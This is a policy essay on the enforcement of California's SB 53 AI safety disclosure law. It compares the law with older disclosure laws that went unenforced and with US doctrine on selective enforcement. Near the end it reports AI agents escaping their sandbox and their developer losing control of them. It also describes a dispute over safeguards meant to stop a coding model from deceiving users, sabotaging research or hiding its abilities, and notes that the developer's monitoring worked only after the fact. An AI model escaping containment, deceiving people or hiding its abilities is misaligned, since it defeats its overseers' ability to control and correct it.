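In California, letting a law lapse for lack of funding could be much easier than repealing it. Repealing SB 53 takes 41 votes in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate and the governor's signature. If the act instead lapsed automatically after three years without enforcement money, a governor who disliked it could end it by striking that single item from the budget three years running. Restoring the money takes two-thirds of both houses, including 27 of the 40 senators, so the governor would need the support of only 14 senators each year. SB 53 passed the Senate with 29 votes, so if three of those senators changed their minds, the governor could end a law that most of the legislature still wanted.

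A much longer lapse period would remove most of this danger. California limits its governors to two four-year terms, so no single governor could deny a law funding for the twenty years or more that West Virginia's cases involved. But a rule that slow would be useless for removing a failed AI law. A fixed expiry date is safer than a short lapse rule because it doesn't depend on whether anyone enforced the law. The governor in office when the date arrived could still veto the renewal, however.

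## Whether firms go on disclosing when nobody enforces

Several older disclosure laws have gone through periods of weak or suspended enforcement, and researchers have counted what companies published during those periods. Disclosure barely changed under some of these laws, while under others it halved or never really began. The counts also measure different things, since a company can publish a document on time that tells its readers almost nothing.

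### Britain's pay gap reports

Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay every year, on their own websites and in a government database. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the duty and can investigate an employer and ask a court to order publication. An employer that ignores the order faces an unlimited fine. After the first deadline, in April 2018, the commission wrote to about 1,500 employers that had not reported. By August it said that every employer it had identified as covered had reported.

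On March 24, 2020, as Britain entered its first Covid lockdown, the government and the commission suspended enforcement for the year. Private employers' reports were due eleven days later. About half as many employers reported by the deadline as the year before, although others reported late.

The pandemic explains some of the fall, but the reports covered pay in April 2019, so employers had already had most of a year to do the calculations. The government had also told employers that it did not expect them to report, which went further than not enforcing the duty. Companies do not have that excuse when a regulator runs out of money and says nothing.

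The commission resumed enforcement in October 2021, and by then reports had returned to about 10,000 a year. The suspension seems to have done little lasting damage to compliance, which counts against the fear that a lapse in enforcement is hard to reverse. However, employers had good reason to think the suspension was temporary.

### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make listed companies report on "conflict minerals": tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo use to raise money. Under the SEC's rule, a company that needs these metals for its products must first ask its suppliers where they came from. If the answers suggest they came from Congo or a neighboring country, the company must investigate further, which is called due diligence, and file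 a longer report.

Business groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court held that part of it violated companies' right to free speech. In April 2017, after the case ended, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the results of their first inquiry. Cooley PubCo (2018), a law firm's blog, notes that this covered even companies that the rule still required to file the longer report.

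The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tracked the filings since they began. There were 1,321 in 2014. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2018) reports 1,165 in 2017, about the same as in the two previous years. The 2017 count is a weak test of the announcement's effect, because the reports were due less than two months after the staff made it, when most of the work was probably done. But the number was similar again in 2018, according to Mondaq (2019), a legal news site. It then fell gradually to 1,005 in 2022 and rose by 12 in 2023, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). Filings fell by an average of 52 a year from 2014 to 2017 and 32 a year from 2017 to 2022, so the decline did not speed up after the announcement.

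Companies also kept complying with the part of the rule that SEC staff had said they would not enforce. Only three companies in GAO's sample of the 2017 filings cited the staff's announcement as a reason for leaving out the longer report. In 2023, an estimated 94 percent of the companies that filed still carried out due diligence.

These figures cover only companies that filed something, so they can't show how many should have filed and didn't. SEC officials told GAO that mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain some of the decline. GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, a report on the 2022 filings, also records a suggestion from industry representatives that some companies may file incomplete reports, or none, because they don't expect the SEC to act. When the SEC wrote the rule, it expected to affect about 6,000 companies, more than four times as many as have ever filed in one year.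 Either that estimate was far too high or many companies decided that the rule did not apply to them.

Companies' reports on where their minerals came from became somewhat more informative even as the threat of enforcement receded. In 2015 an estimated 49 percent of filers reached a preliminary conclusion about the origin, compared with 63 percent in 2023. But about 62 percent of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 said they still could not determine the origin. It is hard to trace because smugglers move gold across borders easily and a phone maker may be several suppliers removed from the mine.

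Pressure between companies probably helped keep disclosure going. Industry representatives told GAO that the rule gave companies a reason to demand answers from suppliers and to consider dropping those that refused. The largest buyers had enough purchasing power to get suppliers to cooperate. Once a manufacturer has put such questions into its contracts, it saves little by not filing the answers. The SEC staff's promise was also limited. They told GAO that the commission could still act against a company that failed to report on its due diligence as the rule required.

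### Clinical trials and slavery statements

The pay gap suspension lasted about a year and a half, but American law on clinical trials has gone largely unenforced for much longer. For most trials of drugs and medical devices, a 2007 act requires the organization running the trial to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, and the National Institutes of Health can withhold grant money.

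In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford University checked the register for the results of 4,209 trials, which were due under a clearer version of the rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results within the year for 41 percent of the trials, and for 64 percent by the time of the check. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018, and the FDA had fined nobody.

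Earlier figures were worse. A 2015 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, led by Monique Anderson of Duke University, found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 13 percent of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012, and at any time for 38 percent. The two studies used different rules to decide which trials were covered, so the comparison is rough, but reporting does seem to have risen without any fines. Clearer rules and publicity may have helped. Journalists published lists of the worst offenders, and Goldacre's group set up a website showing which sponsors are late and the total fines the government could have collected.

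The Oxford team also found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other noncommercial sponsors outside the federal government. The odds were about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. A large drug company has staff whose job is to file results, but a professor with a single trial may have moved to another hospital by the time the results are due.

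The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than three years after the first results were due under the new rules. By 2024 it had sent only a handful of notices and had not imposed a fine.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has an even weaker penalty. Section 54 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing to keep forced labor out of their operations and supply chains. A minister can ask the High Court to order a company to comply, but no minister had done so when Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reviewed the act for the government in 2019. They cited an estimate that 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all.

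Listed companies do better. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting in Britain, published a study of 100 of them. About one in ten had no modern slavery statement, and only around a third of the statements were clear and easy to read.

A company can comply with section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps. Few companies want to admit that, so they write about their values and policies instead. The number of statements is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have looked for forced labor, much as the number of safety frameworks is a poor measure of how thoroughly AI developers test their models.

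### Light bulbs

Spending riders give a cleaner test, because Congress forbids enforcement while leaving the duty in place. The best-known example concerns a product standard, not a disclosure law. In 2007 Congress set efficiency standards that traditional incandescent bulbs could not meet, starting with the 100-watt bulb on January 1, 2012. About two weeks before that date, Congress passed a rider that barred the Department of Energy from spending money to implement or enforce the standards, and it renewed the ban in later budgets.

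Light bulb manufacturers largely complied with the standards even though the rider blocked federal money for enforcement. Their trade association had opposed the rider and said its members would follow the law. The manufacturers had already converted their factories, and the lack of enforcement was most likely to benefit importers that sold cheap bulbs and had spent nothing on conversion. State attorneys general could also enforce the standards without federal money. The old 100-watt bulbs mostly disappeared from shops as stocks ran out, though some sellers still offered "rough service" bulbs, sturdier incandescents that the law exempted.

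The rider did more damage to the next round of standards, because companies that had obeyed a finished rule without enforcement could not obey one that the department had not settled. The 2007 law required the department to consider stricter standards by 2017. If it failed to finish that work properly, a minimum of 45 lumens per watt would apply automatically from 2020. The rider's ban on spending hampered the work, and officials then disagreed about whether the automatic minimum had come into force. The Trump administration decided in 2019 that it had not. The Biden administration reversed that decision in 2022 and phased in enforcement over the following year.

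Bulb makers could check on each other more easily than AI developers can, because a competitor could buy a bulb in a shop and measure it. An AI developer can't measure how carefully a rival tested a model before release.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The closest comparison to an AI disclosure law is an earlier law, New York City's Local Law 144. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates in New York City that it uses the tool. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it that July. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

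The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may call for investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

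*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what happened in the first few months. Researchers listed companies that hired Cornell University graduates or ran large internship programs, removed those far from New York, and picked 391 employers at random. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked each document the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

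In the whole sample, 18 employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is outside the law, so the study does not treat this as 95 percent noncompliance. Under the city's rules, a score counts as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only one of them may need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a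 missing document breaks the law.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs used tools covered by the law. If half did, the 14 audits would mean that about 10 percent of those employers had complied. If only a tenth did, the rate would be about 52 percent. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, and a regulator that relied on what employers post couldn't tell either.

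Employers' replies suggest that many use this freedom. Twenty-six answered the researchers' emails, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. A count of published audits would not capture that response to the law, which is perhaps one its supporters would welcome.

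Auditors told the researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then chose not to publish it. One violation lasting a whole year could in theory cost $547,500, but a city fine was unlikely, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The published results fit this explanation, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall short. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began searching.

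Even the published audits were of little use to applicants. Students searching for them clicked through an average of 19 pages and often ran out of time. The reports were mostly tables with little explanation, and none contained enough information to help a candidate decide whether to apply. They left out 20 percent of the impact ratios, as the city's rules allow, because the groups concerned made up too small a part of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous applicants.

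The number of public audits grew. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors, some of them at the American Civil Liberties Union, collected all 116 audits they knew to be public between July 2023 and early November 2024. They too had great difficulty finding the audits and extracting usable information from them. This total can't give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many employers needed an audit.

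### How New York enforced it

The department that enforced Local Law 144 also had other duties, so the law is better evidence about thin funding than about no funding. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

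The department relied on complaints but had trouble receiving them. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but this offers little reassurance because its main source of evidence was a hotline that usually sent callers elsewhere.

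The department checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the employers posted the results. City officials had an enforcement workbook but did not use it, and they did not consult the city's technology office, though they could have.

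The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review covered only companies that had at least tried to comply and would have missed any employer that had published nothing. Companies that disclose are therefore more exposed than those that stay silent, as they are under AB 2013. A shortage of inspectors can make this worse if they spend their time on the documents that are easiest to find.

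Lack of money explains part of this. The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, yearly monitoring of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it would not study why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations beyond them. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement. If the comptroller is right, the department chose not to look for employers that disclosed nothing.

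In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a new research and analytics division that can help with complex investigations. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing algorithms and customer service chatbots now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws.

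The department may spend additional money on other work before Local Law 144, since it has taken a particular interest in prices and subscriptions. The New York City Council has passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The proposed Power Act would let private parties sue over unfair, deceptive, abusive and unlawful business practices, but Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* reports that its passage is uncertain. Repeating the search of 391 employers would be a cheap way to find out whether the bigger department has made any difference.

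### What AI developers have published

Large AI developers were publishing safety documents before any law required them to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the largest companies did, some only in the final weeks.

The companies were less reliable about reporting on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card the following month. SB 53 was not yet law, so none of these companies broke it. But OpenAI's explanation resembles the replies of the 23 New York employers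 who said that Local Law 144 didn't apply to them.

Companies seem to do better on promises that outsiders can check. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford University scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, using the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, but it was 17 percent for protecting model weights from theft. The low score may partly reflect good security, since companies have reason not to describe their defenses in detail, but readers still learn little about whether the companies kept this commitment.

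The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in December 2025. The compilers added companies and indicators in 2025, so some of the fall reflects a harder test. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and the compilers suggest that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the top.

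The December 2025 index is a useful baseline because SB 53 took effect a few weeks later. One of the subjects companies were most secretive about in it was the computing power they use for training, which determines whether SB 53 covers a developer. The act clearly covers OpenAI and Google. But if a smaller developer near the threshold published no transparency report, outsiders would face the null compliance problem again, because they couldn't tell whether the developer had broken the law or its model had fallen just below 10^26 operations.

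The largest developers prepared for SB 53. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the act took effect and while the state probably had nobody funded to enforce it. This is the clearest support for the view that a careful company complies early. But publishing a framework is also the easiest duty to meet, since the company writes its own, and Anthropic had published similar policies since 2023.

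The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how little a published framework may settle. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. SB 53 had given the watchdog a public framework to check, but the framework's wording was too loose for outsiders to establish whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

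Outsiders can't count California's confidential incident reports until the Office of Emergency Services publishes its first figures in 2027. Even then, a low number could reflect the act's narrow definitions as easily as firms' good behavior or their failure to report.

The European Union deliberately set up a similar test. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with its AI Act from August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. During that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is a poor measure of public disclosure, however, because much of the information the code requires goes to the EU's AI Office instead of the public.

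The EU AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a summary has been published. But developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before August 2025. If a company releases an update to one of these models without a summary, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the company has missed a deadline or still has time.

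### What goes with continued disclosure

Differences among the older laws may explain their different results. Two of the most important are how easily outsiders can tell who a law covers, and who besides the regulator has a use for the information.

| Law | Who is covered | Who else uses the disclosure | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pay gap | Employers with 250 or more staff | Staff, unions, journalists | Reports roughly halved at the suspended deadline |
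| US conflict minerals | Listed companies that need certain metals | Business customers, investors | Filings fell 14 percent from 2017 to 2022 |
| US clinical trials | Sponsors of most drug and device trials | Doctors, researchers, patients | 41 percent on time, 64 percent eventually |
| UK modern slavery | Businesses with £36 million turnover | Investors, campaigners | About 60 percent published |
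| NYC Local Law 144 | Employers that give a hiring tool enough weight | Job seekers, lawyers for rejected applicants | 5 percent posted an audit, compliance rate unknown |

Disclosure was hardest to find under Local Law 144, where employers decide whether they are covered and the person most likely to use an audit is a lawyer suing the employer. Companies disclosed most reliably under the conflict minerals rule, although they too have some freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them. This may be because most of them reported on distant suppliers and could say they were uncertain without admitting wrongdoing. Their customers were also asking for the same information, regardless of the rule.

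A clear list of who must report helps because journalists can name the companies that don't, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. Britain's pay gap law has the clearest reporting threshold of the five, yet half of the reports due still weren't filed on time when the government said it didn't expect companies to report. An official announcement that nobody will enforce a law seems more dangerous when it excuses companies from the whole duty than when it excuses them from one part, as the SEC's did.

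Firm size and routine also affect disclosure. Large drug companies had better disclosure records than small sponsors, and listed British companies published slavery statements more often than businesses in general. These organizations have compliance departments, and once a report is an annual routine, someone has to decide to stop it and may be questioned for doing so. That should help compliance with SB 53, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

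Five laws are too few to separate these influences. The sample is also skewed, because researchers tend to study compliance with laws that people already suspect companies of ignoring. Compliance rates under unenforced laws in general may therefore be higher than in this sample.

AI developers are fewer and more closely watched than the companies in all these studies. A mid-sized British manufacturer can omit its slavery statement for years before anyone notices, but when a leading AI company releases a model, thousands of people look for the safety report the same day. The large developers are therefore unlikely to stop publishing altogether, as many employers did in 2020, even if California cuts its enforcement budget.

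But only the public duties get this attention, not the confidential ones. Disclosure is also riskier for AI developers than it was for most companies in these studies, because reporting a dangerous capability or an escaped model can lead to a lawsuit or delay a release worth billions of dollars. On the confidential duties, AI developers look more like the New York employers who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

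The outcome is also less stable because there are so few companies. When one of a thousand companies stops filing conflict minerals reports, the others may never hear of it. If one of the few leading AI developers began publishing two-page summaries instead of full test results and suffered no consequences, its competitors would know within hours, and each would have to decide whether to keep publishing more than its rivals.

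## Who is singled out when a dormant disclosure law is used

An attorney general who starts enforcing SB 53 after a quiet period has to choose which company to sue first. If several developers have broken the law, that company will ask why he chose it over its rivals. Karsteter, in an essay for the University of Cincinnati Law Review, argues that dormant laws let officials pick their targets, and that those targets can object only afterwards, in court. She writes mainly about statutes that judges have already declared unconstitutional, so a target can expect to win. SB 53 is valid, so a developer that had broken it would have to show that the state chose it for an unlawful reason, which is much harder.

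### When officials may choose

American law lets officials enforce selectively. In *Oyler v. Boles* (1962), West Virginia prisoners complained that the state imposed longer sentences on some repeat offenders and ignored others. The Supreme Court held that deliberate selectivity is lawful unless it rests on an unjustifiable standard such as race or religion. Business regulators have similar freedom. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car parts maker asked the Court to delay an order against its pricing until the Federal Trade Commission had dealt with competitors who priced the same way. The Court refused, leaving the commission to decide whether to pursue one firm or the whole industry unless it plainly abused its discretion.

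The classic case of unlawful selection is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's supervisors. The ordinance did not mention race, but the supervisors refused permission to Yick Wo and about 200 other Chinese applicants while letting about 80 people who were not Chinese run laundries under similar conditions. The Supreme Court ordered Yick Wo's release from jail.

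David Wayte refused to register for the military draft in 1980 and wrote to the government to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had failed to register, but the government pursued only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. It first urged them to register, and charged those who still refused. Wayte argued that this policy singled out protesters, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). A defendant has to show that the policy had a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, which means that officials adopted it at least partly because it would harm a particular group, and not just knowing that it would.

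The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made claims of selective prosecution harder to investigate. Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles asked to see the government's files. They offered a study showing that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases that the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Court said they first needed evidence that prosecutors had not prosecuted comparable suspects of other races. Critics reply that the government often holds the only records that would identify those suspects, so some people with valid claims can never prove them. In *United States v. Bass* (2002), the Court rejected a similar request from a defendant facing the death penalty because the nationwide charging statistics he relied on did not show how comparable defendants had been charged.

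A case under SB 53 would go to a California court, where the rules are close to the federal ones. In *Murgia v. Municipal Court* (1975), the state's supreme court let members of a farm workers' union seek evidence that officials had prosecuted them because they belonged to it. A California appeals court later adopted *Armstrong*'s stricter threshold for such requests.

A company could instead claim that the state treated it differently for no rational reason, without alleging hostility to any group. The Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), where a village had demanded a wider strip of land from one homeowner than from her neighbors. But the Court later indicated that this theory does not suit decisions that are discretionary by nature, such as an officer's choice to ticket only one of many speeding drivers.

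### Retaliation for speech

If officials illegally single out an AI developer, the reason is more likely to be something the company said, such as criticism of a governor or opposition to a bill. The First Amendment prohibits officials from punishing a company for such speech. Race and religion will seldom be the reason when the defendant is an AI developer.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator who allegedly used real violations as leverage. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which was investigating unlawful insurance policies sold to gun owners. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment even though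 the policies were illegal. But an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo could not be held liable for damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

*Vullo* would apply closely to an attorney general who offered to overlook a missing transparency report if a developer withdrew its opposition to a bill. The offer would violate the First Amendment even if he never sued.

A law's long disuse can help prove retaliation. Sylvia Gonzalez, a city council member in Castle Hills, Texas, organized a petition against the city manager. At a council meeting the mayor asked her for the petition, which turned out to be in her binder, and police later obtained a warrant for her arrest on a charge of tampering with a government record. She searched ten years of local cases and found nobody charged for anything similar. In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Supreme Court said that courts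 should consider this evidence even though she could not name anyone who had done the same thing without being arrested. Her case concerned an arrest, so a company fighting a civil penalty could use it only by analogy. A developer sued under SB 53 in 2040, after fourteen years without a case, could present a similar survey, but in 2026 there is too little enforcement history for a survey to show much.

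Investigations can be retaliatory too. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened a consumer protection inquiry into Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after the group reported in 2023 that X was showing advertisements beside extremist posts. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking his demand for documents, finding that the group was likely to prove retaliation. AI companies are exposed to similar investigations because a state can issue a subpoena without proving a breach, and answering one costs money.

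### Five companies and one critic

Suppose five developers have all broken SB 53 in the same way, and one of them is the governor's loudest critic. The attorney general has money for one case and picks the critic. A random choice would pick the critic 20 percent of the time, so one case doesn't prove that the attorney general singled it out. If the attorney general later chooses among the same five and picks the critic again, the probability that two independent random choices would both pick the critic is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

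An observer's conclusion also depends on how likely bias seemed beforehand. Imagine someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the office wants to punish the critic, and that a biased office would always choose it. After one case, the probability of bias is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36 percent. The same formula gives these results for other numbers:

| Companies in breach | Cases, all against the one critic | Chance under random choice | Chance of bias, starting from 10 percent |
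|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 percent | 36 percent |
| 5 | 2 | 4 percent | 74 percent |
| 50 | 1 | 2 percent | 85 percent |

One enforcement case in an industry of fifty companies is stronger evidence of bias than two cases in an industry of five. Frontier AI has few companies, so unfair selection is hard to detect there.

The evidence is weaker still for two reasons. The second choice is rarely independent of the first, because an office that has spent a year studying one company's records already has the staff and documents for another case against it. There may also be more than one critic. Many large AI companies have quarreled publicly with some government. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's company asked a federal court to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". If three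 of the five companies in breach had publicly opposed the attorney general, a random choice would fall on one of those three 60 percent of the time.

SB 53 also makes comparable violators hard to find. *Armstrong*'s test assumes that many people have broken the same rule, but SB 53 holds each large developer to its own promises. If two companies release a model without outside testing and only one had promised such testing, only that one has broken the law. Even if all five companies were in breach, each might have broken a different promise. The company that the state sues also can't easily prove that its rivals are in breach, because their incident reports are confidential and their test records are private. It would need some evidence of their breaches before it could get the state's files on them.

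### How a company comes to official attention

Selection usually begins before any official makes a decision. ARI expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. Newspapers write more about famous companies, and large companies have more employees who might send a tip. A careless but little-known developer could escape notice for years.

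A company's wealth may also attract a case. Every developer that SB 53 can penalize is rich enough to pay. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law have no overall limit, so an office that uses them to fund further suits has a financial reason to prefer a defendant with many customers. A company about to sell shares is also an attractive target because it may settle quickly to reassure investors. Considering wealth does not make the choice of defendant unlawful, because neither rich nor poor companies are a protected group.

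Enforcement of a disclosure law is most troubling when companies are singled out because they were candid. A company that publishes detailed test results gives critics more to compare with its promises than one that publishes two vague pages. *Wayte* suggests that a state may lawfully build its cases from such disclosures. The draft protesters in that case were prosecuted because they had written to the government, while men who said nothing mostly were not. A developer sued over mistakes it had reported itself would have the same complaint, and would probably lose for the same reason.

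The attack on Hugging Face is an imperfect example of how disclosure can draw enforcement towards the companies that disclose. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and others might have had failures they had not disclosed. Meta made a similar disclosure days later. When 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, they took several of their demands for documents almost word for word from the company's announcement. The California Attorney General's Office also relies on OpenAI's admissions about losing control of its agents in its lawsuit. But OpenAI would have drawn attention even if it had kept quiet, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI.

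Political enmity leaves the least evidence of the four reasons for singling someone out. An official who wants to punish a critic can nearly always cite one of the other three, and that reason may also be true.

### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The United States has revived one dormant disclosure law against prominent people. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. Under the act, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company must register with the Justice Department and report what they do and what they are paid. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

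Prosecutors rarely used the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Justice Department's inspector general counted seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. The unit in charge of the law relied on letters asking people to register, and many registered late.

Prosecutors rarely used the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) until the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. In October 2017, special counsel Robert Mueller charged Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, under the act over his work for Ukraine's former president. Manafort's lawyer objected that the government had brought that charge only six times since 1966, but Manafort pleaded guilty the next year to a conspiracy that included violating FARA.

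Manafort's case combined several of the routes described above. By Mueller's account, the department first questioned him in September 2016, after a run of press reports about him. It would probably never have written to someone who had attracted no press coverage. The charges covered both his failure to register and false statements in the letters his lawyers sent in reply.

Manafort could also point to two Washington lobbying firms that had worked on the same Ukrainian campaign without registering under FARA. Both registered late, in 2017, and one belonged to Tony Podesta, a prominent Democratic lobbyist. Prosecutors investigated the firms and closed the case in 2019 without charges. A court would still not have considered the firms comparable to Manafort. They said they had relied on assurances that their client was independent of the Ukrainian government, and the evidence suggested that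 his side had misled them. He also faced money laundering charges.

Prominence explains who was charged in the revival of the Foreign Agents Registration Act better than party does. In 2019 prosecutors charged Gregory Craig, who had been White House counsel under Barack Obama, over statements about his own work for Ukraine, and a jury acquitted him. Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to violate the act. Prominence matters because charging a well-known person warns everyone else, and new registrations did rise after the first charges.

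In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi restricted criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". She also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, partly to end what she called abuses of prosecutorial discretion. The Justice Department would concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance, but a 2024 appeals court ruling had already weakened civil enforcement. The department had sued the casino owner Steve Wynn in 2022 to make him register as an agent of China, its first such suit in more than three decades. The court ruled that the department could not force him to register once the alleged relationship had ended. An agent who stays silent until the work is over may therefore face neither criminal charges nor a civil suit.

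The text of FARA hardly changed between 2015 and 2025, yet the risk of ignoring it rose sharply and then fell. Something similar could happen to SB 53 whenever California elects a new attorney general. FARA has hundreds or thousands of potential defendants, so researchers can look for patterns in who gets charged. SB 53 applies to only a handful of AI developers, which is too few to show such patterns.

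### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for the model, the first that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its users, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

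Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous but was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the safeguards as applying only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own promises and change them.

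Much of the evidence came from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. In it, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model with high cyber ability. It said it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also disclosed that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate as a formal safeguard against these risks.

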